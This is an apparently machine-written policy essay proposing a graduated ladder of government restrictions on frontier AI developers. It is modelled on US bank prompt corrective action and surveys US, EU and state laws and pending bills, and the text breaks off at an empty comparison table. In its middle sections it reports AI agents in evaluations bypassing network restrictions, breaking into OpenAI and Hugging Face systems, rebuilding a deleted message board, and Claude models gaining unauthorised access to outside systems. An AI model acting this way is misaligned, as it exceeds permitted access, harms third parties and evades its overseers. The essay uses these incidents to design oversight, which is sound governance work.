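# Restrictions for Each Step of a Graduated Intervention Ladder for AI Developers

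## How bank supervisors escalate, and what can be restricted at an AI developer

An intervention ladder is a set of restrictions that a government arranges in advance from mild to severe. A regulator who finds a firm in trouble starts at the level, or rung, that fits the problem and moves up if the firm fails to fix it. The best-known example is prompt corrective action in US banking (12 U.S.C. § 1831o), under which federal agencies tighten restrictions on a bank as its capital falls. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.

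Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, face much weaker outside control than banks do. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), outsiders at most of these companies can raise questions, issue warnings or go public, but cannot stop anything. Several proposals would change that by copying parts of bank regulation.

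### Why Congress fixed the steps in advance

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund long-term fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost roughly $25 billion, but the separate fund that insured thrifts held $6.3 billion.

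So the thrift regulator waited, a policy that economists call forbearance. It cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent of insured accounts to 3 percent and loosened the accounting rules so that some losses took years to show. The failures eventually cost about $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion. That total overstates the cost of waiting, since some of the thrifts that failed later were still solvent in 1983. *FDICIA's Prompt Corrective Action Provisions* (Pike and Thomson, 1992) cites an estimate that the delay added $66 billion.

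Lack of money was only part of the reason regulators delayed. According to the FDIC history, the thrift regulator generally had five or fewer enforcement lawyers through 1984, and they compromised on the terms of orders and brought only their strongest cases. The regulator paid its examiners about a third less than the Federal Reserve did, and thrifts kept hiring the good ones away. Pike and Thomson also cite the economist Edward Kane's argument that regulators answer to political clients as well as taxpayers and have interests of their own, which makes delay attractive even when it is expensive.

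The thrift regulator imposed growth limits in 1984, after the collapse of a Texas thrift that had grown from $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in about two years. Undercapitalised thrifts could grow only by the interest credited on existing deposits, and other thrifts needed approval to grow by more than 25 percent a year. Growth across the industry fell from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to under 10 percent in 1985, but the FDIC counted 695 insolvent thrifts at the end of 1984 and still counted 672 at the end of 1987. The limits slowed the industry's growth without fixing its insolvency, a distinction that matters for any cap on an AI company's growth.

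In 1988 the economists George Benston and George Kaufman proposed tying the regulator's response to an institution's financial condition, with closure at or near insolvency. Congress enacted a similar scheme in December 1991. The table outlines its steps, as codified in *12 USC 1831o*.

| Condition of the bank | What follows |
|---|---|
| Undercapitalised: below any required minimum | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. It may not grow unless the agency has accepted the plan and the growth fits it. It needs approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business. |
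| Significantly undercapitalised, or undercapitalised without an acceptable plan that it is carrying out | The agency must take at least one further measure, such as forcing a share sale or merger, limiting dealings with affiliates, ending risky activities or changing the management. |
| Critically undercapitalised | The agency must appoint a receiver (who winds the bank up) or a conservator (who runs it) within 90 days, unless it documents, with the FDIC's agreement, why another course would work better. |

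A bank that fails to produce a plan or carry it out can drop a step even if its capital hasn't fallen. An agency that decides not to appoint a receiver must renew that decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it became so, the agency must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets a narrow set of conditions.

Agencies can act on judgement as well as on capital figures. After notice and a chance for a hearing, an agency may treat a bank more harshly than its capital alone would justify if the bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition or engages in an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC and FDIC have just defined such a practice in a rule in force since 2 November, which Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) summarises. A practice qualifies if it departs from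 generally accepted standards of prudent operation and, if continued, is likely to materially harm the bank's finances or threaten the insurance fund with a material loss. Because this test covers only financial harm, and an AI company could endanger many outsiders while its own finances were sound, a drafter cannot copy the phrase into an AI statute and expect it to have the same effect.

Small Business Bank of Lenexa, Kansas, went through the later steps in the summer of 2026. The Federal Reserve had already given it a cease-and-desist order in 2023 over staffing, internal controls and lending, Banking Dive reported. On 29 June 2026, the Federal Reserve issued a directive giving the bank 30 days to sell shares, find a buyer or recover some other way. The title of the Federal Reserve's *Prompt Corrective Action Directive Issued Upon Consent* (2026) indicates that the bank agreed to it. The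 directive therefore resembles a consent order, a binding settlement in which a company accepts duties set by a regulator, usually without admitting fault. Before the 30 days were up, the bank's capital fell to the critical level, and on 17 July the Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner (2026) closed it and appointed the FDIC as receiver. Its one office was due to reopen the following Monday as a branch of another bank.

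The bank rules have known defects. Using figures from March 1992, Pike and Thomson found that the proposed capital levels would catch 291 commercial banks, while the FDIC's list of problem banks had 981 institutions. Richards notes in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991* that government auditors who studied the rules after the 2008 financial crisis concluded that they may work poorly when a bank's condition declines quickly. The second defect is more worrying in rules for AI developers.

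### From chips to users

Developing a frontier model requires many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that the developer owns or rents. An order can limit how many of these chips the developer may use, and for what.

The developer uses the chips for a training run, the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. The size of a run is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Under *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, training a model past 10^26 operations would make a company a "frontier developer" in law, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 50,000 such chips would need 23 days. A regulator can cap the size of the next run or halt one that is under way. Counting operations is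 an imperfect way to limit capability, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for those improvements, so that equal amounts give roughly equal capability.

A training run produces files containing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and copying the files is much faster and cheaper than training at this scale. Orders at this stage can specify where copies are stored and who may access them. The most severe is custody of weights, in which the government takes possession of the weights or exclusive control over access to them. The US government has sought information about this stage before. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in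 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The order told the Commerce Department to require developers of certain powerful models to report on their training runs and on who owned and possessed the weights.

Deployment means making a model available for use, either internally, to the developer's own staff and systems, or externally, to outsiders. Developers typically test models and use them internally before releasing them, and serious trouble can start at that stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using,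 but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

A release ban bars a developer from deploying a new model externally but leaves its existing models in service. It would not have prevented any of those incidents, which all happened in training or testing. To cover those stages, an order has to govern the test environment and the developer's own use of the model. It might require a safety case before staff use a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The order would also have to take effect faster than the bank rules, which allow 45 days to write a plan, because agents can rebuild within days what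 their operators removed.

Outsiders then get the model in one of two ways. Some send requests through an interface to a model that runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can turn away some users, block some kinds of request or switch the model off, and a regulator can order any of these. Others download the weights themselves, and no order to the developer can recall those copies. A restriction on a downloadable model must therefore be imposed before release. Controls on an interface can also fail. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) says that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and that it is hard to prevent misuse of a deployed model robustly. Both problems are reasons to have orders available at the earlier points too. US policy has so far focused largely on release. The Center for American Progress argues that the nominally voluntary framework in a June 2026 executive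 order amounts to de facto licensing.

A regulator can also act on the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The bank ladder works this way, since growth limits and management changes apply to the bank rather than to individual loans. Equivalent measures at an AI developer include new managers, a required number of safety staff and an independent monitor. The monitor is an outside person or firm who works inside the company to check whether it is obeying an order. The developer can also be required to follow a remediation plan, an approved programme for fixing the fault that led to the restriction, which is equivalent to a bank's capital plan.

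Orders aimed at the company are also more likely to limit leakage, the movement of restricted work or use to rivals, affiliates or other countries, at least when it moves to an affiliate with the same owner. The House bill's definition of catastrophic risk is similarly broad, covering risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.

### The case for supervising developers like banks

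Peter Wills argues for bank-style supervision of AI companies in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI. Under this kind of supervision, officials can get information that the public never sees by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at any level. They also have discretion over how to respond, from informal advice to formal enforcement. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would give supervisors the power to prohibit, delay or undo a deployment, or to order changes to it. Access to inside information would also let them find out about models that a developer is using privately and has not announced.

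Wills argues that supervision is warranted only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, supervision could achieve it, and the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. Wills thinks frontier developers meet these conditions. Fixed rules would go out of date quickly, and many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so a government gains by watching closely and keeping its stronger powers in reserve. Wills concedes that supervisors may defer too much to the companies or act arbitrarily, and that the secrets supervisors hold would attract hackers.

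Wills wants to give AI supervisors a good deal of discretion, but Congress wrote the 1991 bank rules because thrift supervisors had used theirs to put off closing insolvent firms. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Pike and Thomson quote a Senate lawyer, Richard Carnell, who said the 1991 act "neither ended nor sought to end regulatory discretion". Agencies still set most of the capital levels and choose among measures on the middle step, but they can no longer let a deadline pass without acting or giving written reasons. An AI statute could likewise fix the rungs and the latest date for a decision while leaving the supervisor to choose the particular order.

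The harder condition to meet is that supervision could achieve its objective. The thrift regulator had legal powers similar to those of the bank agencies but used them much less often because it lacked staff and money and was too close to the industry. An AI supervisor would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than any government. Wills argues that public service and real decision-making authority will attract some people anyway, but this is a weak answer given the thrift regulator's experience.

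Supervisors who examine firms one at a time can also miss dangers that build up across an industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) addresses this by borrowing the buffers, stress tests and coordinated responses that governments adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. These measures complement a ladder for individual developers but don't replace it, because someone still has to decide what a particular company must stop doing and order it to stop.

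A supervisor needs legal power over the company. A bank cannot operate without a charter, and a supervisor's orders carry weight partly because the government can take the bank away from its owners. Wills would create similar power over AI developers by statute, prohibiting any developer that does not submit to supervision from certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power. In extreme cases the supervisor could then revoke the developer's licence.

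## Matching each restriction to a level of concern

A supervisor who can revoke a developer's licence also needs milder measures and an order in which to use them. Bank law ranks its measures by one number, the capital ratio. AI developers have no equivalent, so whoever drafts the ladder has to rank the measures some other way. US officials currently act without a published ranking. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". Companies' own commitments can be just as vague. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one provider promises to pause development "when necessary" and to remove a model from the market "as a last resort", but gives too little detail on what would trigger either step.

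### Five tests

Developer A, a fictional company, used 2 × 10^26 operations of training compute last quarter. Its flagship model serves 30 million people and 5,000 firms, and a successor has completed 60 percent of its training.

The supervisor should first ask whether a measure would address the actual fault. If agents running on the unfinished successor break out of Developer A's test environment, a release ban would not stop them. Nor would halting the successor's training stop criminals who have found a way around the flagship's safeguards. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a narrow measure aimed at the actual fault, which OpenAI chose for itself that year. A model in limited internal use had failed in ways the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to build new tests.

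How fast a measure acts also matters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures under which OpenAI's monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. A developer with such a system can obey a halt order almost immediately. Hiring competent safety staff takes months, and a cap on the size of the next training run has no effect until that run reaches it.

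Supervisors will often act on incomplete evidence, so it matters whether they can undo a measure. Halting a training run is easier to undo than dismissing a chief executive, who is unlikely to return. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the latest copy, though they lose the weeks the run was halted.

Some orders are also much easier to check than others. Anyone with an account can see whether a model is on sale, but compliance with a compute cap depends on definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several that a regulator would have to settle, such as whether to count computation used to produce artificial training data, or the parts of a run that fail and have to be repeated. Until these are settled, two honest accountants could reach different totals for Developer A's last quarter.

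The last test is whom the restriction would harm besides the developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down for all users. Fable 5 became widely available again 18 days later, while Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations the government had approved. Anthropic had unveiled the models just days before the order, so few customers could have come to rely on them. Developer A's 5,000 firms would lose much more in a similar shutdown.

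The table scores each measure against the tests, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). For the first test, it lists the fault each measure addresses instead of a score, because the result depends on what has gone wrong. The scores are rough judgements for a company in Developer A's position, and a supervisor who knows more should change them.

| Measure | Fault it reaches | Speed | Ease of undoing | Ease of checking | Sparing outsiders |
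|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and an independent monitor | Weak oversight inside the company | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Limits on internal access and tools | Agents that escape or do damage in testing or staff use | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Cap on training compute | Capability that grows faster than safeguards | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Release ban | A new model unfit for outside use | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Halt to one training run | A dangerous model still in training | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
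| Limits on outside users or uses | Misuse of a model in service | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Replaced management | Leaders who ignore or evade orders | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Withdrawal of a model in service | A model too dangerous for its present users | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Custody of weights | A developer that can't or won't secure its weights | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Custody scores badly on checking because officials can count the copies they hold but can hardly prove that no others exist.

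### A draft ladder

A mistaken order does most damage when it is hard to undo and hurts outsiders, so those two scores should decide how high a measure sits. Adding them gives five rungs:

1. Safety staff and a monitor, limits on internal access and tools, or a compute cap (total 6).
2. A release ban or a halt to one training run (total 5).
3. Limits on outside users or uses, or replaced management (total 4).
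4. Withdrawal of a model in service (total 3).
5. Custody of weights (total 2).

Within a rung, the supervisor chooses the measure that addresses the problem, much as bank agencies choose among several measures at the middle step of their own ladder. If a measure is slow to take effect, the supervisor may need to add a faster one in the meantime. Where compliance is hard to check, the order should also appoint a monitor.

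The sums are crude, but doubling the weight of either score only reorders some of the middle measures and leaves the first rung and custody where they are. A more serious objection is that the totals ignore the cost to the developer. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments after the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". One reason to leave this cost out of the ranking is that a developer's owners should bear more of the cost of a fault than its customers do. It still matters when the supervisor chooses between two measures that would both work, and a developer that challenges an order will raise it.

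The order used for banks would put some of these measures in different places, but a bank's growth limit carries over to the first rung. The closest match in current bills is in the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or what goes into developing its models.

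Restrictions are harder to match to the higher steps of the ladder. Halting training affects outsiders less than withdrawing a model does, because nobody outside the company depends on an unfinished model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept many research workloads paused until it had moved them to secured environments, starting with safety and alignment work. That pause mostly affected OpenAI's own research, whereas the June order cut off every user of two Anthropic models. A drafter who followed bank regulation might still rank halting training as more severe. Bank agencies can make a weak bank give up a risky activity well before they close it, so the drafter might compare withdrawing one model to losing a product line, and halting training, the core of the business, to something close to closure.

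*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes an international plan that applies restrictions in a similar order. Governments would restrict training above certain compute thresholds but let companies keep running existing systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone built a system that was, governments would also monitor how companies ran their models, or allow only approved models. Likewise, if Developer A's flagship is itself the danger, Developer A would have to take it out of service, because halting its successor would not be enough.

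### Calculating restrictions from a score

Pranav Mehta proposes a more mechanical way to decide how strict to be. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, published in July 2026, covers models that developers use internally and would start as a voluntary pilot. Under Basel III, a set of international bank standards, a bank must hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta would similarly require stronger controls, or buffers, for riskier models. The main measure of risk is Effective Compute-at-Risk:

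ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A powerful model isolated from other systems and users would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for highly capable models.

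Mehta considers a hypothetical research agent, Model X, with 3 × 10^26 operations of effective compute and about 400 users on the developer's staff. Its autonomy is 0.70 because it has broad access to tools, and its reach is 0.15 because it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the developer's production systems. Multiplying effective compute, autonomy and reach gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of the agent's tool access, so Mehta uses the top of the plausible range for autonomy and reach, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the incomplete disclosure moves Model X into that tier.

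Model X then falls short on two further measures. The developer and outside testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to make it misbehave, but only 588 of those hours count after discounts for testers who lack independence or full access, and the minimum is 1,000. On a test of whether it stays safe under attack and in unfamiliar conditions, it scores 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75. The developer must therefore confine the model to an isolated network and suspend its write access to the pipeline until an independent audit. The developer also may not give the model more users or tools, and must have outsiders evaluate it before anyone reconsiders its tier. Mehta calls all the thresholds illustrative. Although Model X is in the top tier, nearly all of these controls belong on the first rung of the draft ladder.

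Mehta expects developers to game the scores, as banks did when they chose flattering assumptions for their own risk models. The Basel rules now prevent a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets from going below 72.5 percent of the standard one. The equivalent for AI would be standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, with outside auditors checking the results.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. A developer has no balance sheet of capabilities for an auditor to check, and no market continually reprices the risk it poses. Capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, so supervisors have less time to form a judgement. Central banks can lend to stop a panic, but nobody has a comparable remedy once a dangerous AI system has spread, so the restrictions on a ladder's top rungs have to work before the harm occurs.

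Mehta also anticipates a harsher criticism, that without these conditions the ratios and tiers only look rigorous and give false assurance. The worked example lends this some support. Across the ranges Mehta gives for autonomy and reach, Model X's score varies almost fourfold, from about 1.7 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25, and the boundary of the top tier falls inside that range. The compute term is also weak. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, and to the finding that such models do better when they have more time to think about an answer, a gain that training compute doesn't measure. And because Mehta measures autonomy against the rest of the industry, a model's score would fall whenever a rival built a more autonomous one, even though the model could do as much damage as before.

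Mehta replies that the framework borrows the function of the bank rules but not their form, and that pilot exercises would calibrate the measures and could show that they are wrong. That is a fair answer for a voluntary pilot, where a bad estimate means some extra testing for a company, but it would not be enough for a binding order that a court may review. The controls on Model X are sensible because it can write to production systems, has had too little independent testing and behaves unreliably under pressure. A supervisor could cite those facts in an order without using the formula. The scores are more useful for getting information from developers, since the formula treats a company more strictly the less it discloses.

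### Escalating by incident, and skipping rungs

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system that escalates as events unfold. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a safety case arguing that the model poses no national security risk. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate containment where necessary and investigate the cause. It could then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

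Ortega says that the regime "ratchets upwards" as models gain dangerous capabilities. But its three phases are stages in handling a single incident, and Ortega leaves open how severe a remedy should be, which a ladder has to specify. Developers would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible in their safety cases, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency could review the cases before release. The regime covers only publicly deployed models and Mehta's covers only internal ones, so a supervisor would need something like both. Neither sets out the ladder's most severe restrictions. Mehta assumes that the major developers will comply and leaves those that don't to later work.

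Ortega's proposal is most helpful on emergencies, because it separates containing a problem from fixing it. In one of its precedents, the Federal Aviation Administration closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, when nobody knew which flights were safe. The agency later issued a much narrower and less disruptive order requiring reinforced cockpit doors.

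A supervisor should likewise skip a rung when the lower measures couldn't take effect before the harm, or when the developer disobeys, as under the bank rules. In an emergency, the table's speed column is a better guide than severity. For example, replacing the management is drastic but would take too long to contain the harm.

Skipping steps on the ladder needs limits, and the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, offers a template. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require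 a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it.

Other bills would give officials the most severe powers on the ladder without the milder ones. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. Hashim and colleagues note that under the SAFE AI Act, officials could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would become available only after 18 months. Officials who can only order a shutdown may hesitate to do so, as thrift regulators hesitated to close insolvent firms, or may order one for faults that a milder order would have fixed.

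If agents running on Developer A's successor broke out of testing, the supervisor could halt the run that day without first trying a staffing order or a compute cap. Once investigators traced the escape to, say, an unguarded network connection, the supervisor could replace the halt with limits on the model's internal access while engineers closed the gap. The flagship's 30 million users would keep their service throughout.

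## Finding the legal power for each order

A supervisor would need legal authority to halt Developer A's training run on the day its agents escaped, and no US statute clearly grants it. In 2024 LawAI surveyed the federal powers officials might use on frontier developers and concluded that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. That is still true at the end of 2026. The European Union has some of the missing powers, and four bills in Congress would supply most of the others.

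### What US officials can use now

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. According to LawAI, most of the FTC's data security cases ended in settlements, in which companies agreed to particular security practices and outside audits. In several, the companies also had to delete models they had built with illegally collected data.

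These settlements are useful precedents for appointing an independent monitor and for withdrawing a model. But because the companies settled, no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed the same terms on a company that refused them. The unfairness test also fits some faults badly. If Developer A's agents broke into another firm's network, the FTC would have to explain how that injured consumers. A contested case could also take years.

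The President can attach conditions to federal contracts. A condition might require contractors to hire auditors, or forbid them to release a large model until an outside expert has certified it as safe. LawAI thinks courts would probably uphold this, since they have generally required only a reasonably close connection between a condition and economical and efficient government purchasing. That may be too confident, because federal courts disagreed over whether the law behind this power let President Biden require contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and telling a company how to train its models would require reading that law at least as broadly. A developer could also avoid the conditions by giving up its federal contracts, unless the government also barred its contractors from dealing with developers that refused.

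Emergency powers are broader in theory. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national during a declared emergency. The emergency must arise at least in substantial part abroad, so the act fits a foreign theft of weights better than a fault in a US company's test environment. The act also exempts "informational materials", an exemption federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the Court would be wary of other new uses.

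Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take control of certain devices that emit radio waves. LawAI considers an argument that this covers data centres but thinks officials are unlikely to rely on it, because no President has ever used the power. Export controls are a firmer legal basis for blocking foreign users from a model, as the June order against Anthropic showed. The government would most likely cite the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to justify taking custody of a model's weights.

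Official policy opposes a standing system of restrictions. President Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly rejected mandatory licensing and preclearance, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic. The two orders are legally compatible because export controls rest on their own statute, but a developer could hardly have predicted the Commerce order from the executive order.

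### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, express power to take a model off the market. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission can demand documents about such a model and evaluate it. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer comply with the Act's duties, take steps to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

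Although the Act calls these measures requests, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Developer A could owe up to €600 million if its turnover were €20 billion. The Commission can also talk to the developer first and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding, much like a consent order.

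Article 93 gives little guidance on when to escalate. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Withdrawal and recall are harsher, but a request for either must meet only the general condition of being necessary and appropriate. EU courts require the Commission to act proportionately, which should stop it from recalling a model over a minor fault. A drafter of a US ladder would still do better to write a stricter test for each harsher step.

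The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore withdraw Developer A's flagship model but probably could not halt work on its unfinished successor. Since the power covers only the EU market, Developer A could also stop serving Europe and keep operating elsewhere.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Those duties concern uses such as hiring and are separate from the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August. The four months since then have been too short for courts to settle the limits of those powers.

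### State laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model they deploy and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. The act puts the responsible office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks.

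Neither law lets an official order any of the nine measures on the draft ladder. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks.

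SB 53 gives a developer's own promises some legal force. If Developer A's framework said it would pause training after an escape, and Developer A kept training, California could fine the company. But the developer writes the promise, so it can keep the wording vague, like the provider that undertook to pause "when necessary", or change the framework and publish its reasons. The maximum fine is also small for a company that spends billions of dollars on training.

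California and New York may not learn of some escapes. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, their laws generally define a critical safety incident as one that causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, while a June 2026 federal draft did not require such harm.

### Four bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the most carefully limited emergency powers of the four. In the July version, an order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer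 that disobeys could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violations would be crimes. At that rate, ignoring one final order for its full 90 days could cost a developer $900 million.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been a difficult case under this test. OpenAI would have had to report the incident because the agents had escaped control and carried out a cyberattack. But to halt the work, the Secretary would have had to find that harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage was impending.

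Below that level, the July version relies mainly on outside verifiers. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending must hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures. If the verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier has seven days after that to judge whether it is enough. The House text sets fines for developers that fail to respond or mislead officials, but not for declining the advice. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill has few steps between unheeded advice and an emergency order.

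Large developers would also have to register before they could develop or operate a frontier model. But they would only have to provide addresses, owners and contacts, not evidence of safety. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, so Developer A could train unregistered for a year by paying $3.65 million.

The bill's sponsor has since revised it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state law even more broadly. For that reason, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft harmful on balance, though otherwise the best federal proposal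 so far.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verifiers. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

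The SAFE AI Act, the House discussion draft that would allow limits on growth in capabilities, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies' own staff could use them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. According to a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would include civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

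The AI Kill Switch Act is the narrowest of the four. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, so its exact scope is not yet known.

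The table compares these powers with the measures on the draft ladder. "Clear" means that a law or bill names the measure or plainly includes it. "Arguable" means that a lawyer would have to stretch the wording or fill a gap in it. The FRONTIER column is based on the July version, and the columns for the other bills are based on descriptions by their sponsors and by reporters.

| Measure | US law now | EU AI Act | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Kill Switch |
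|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
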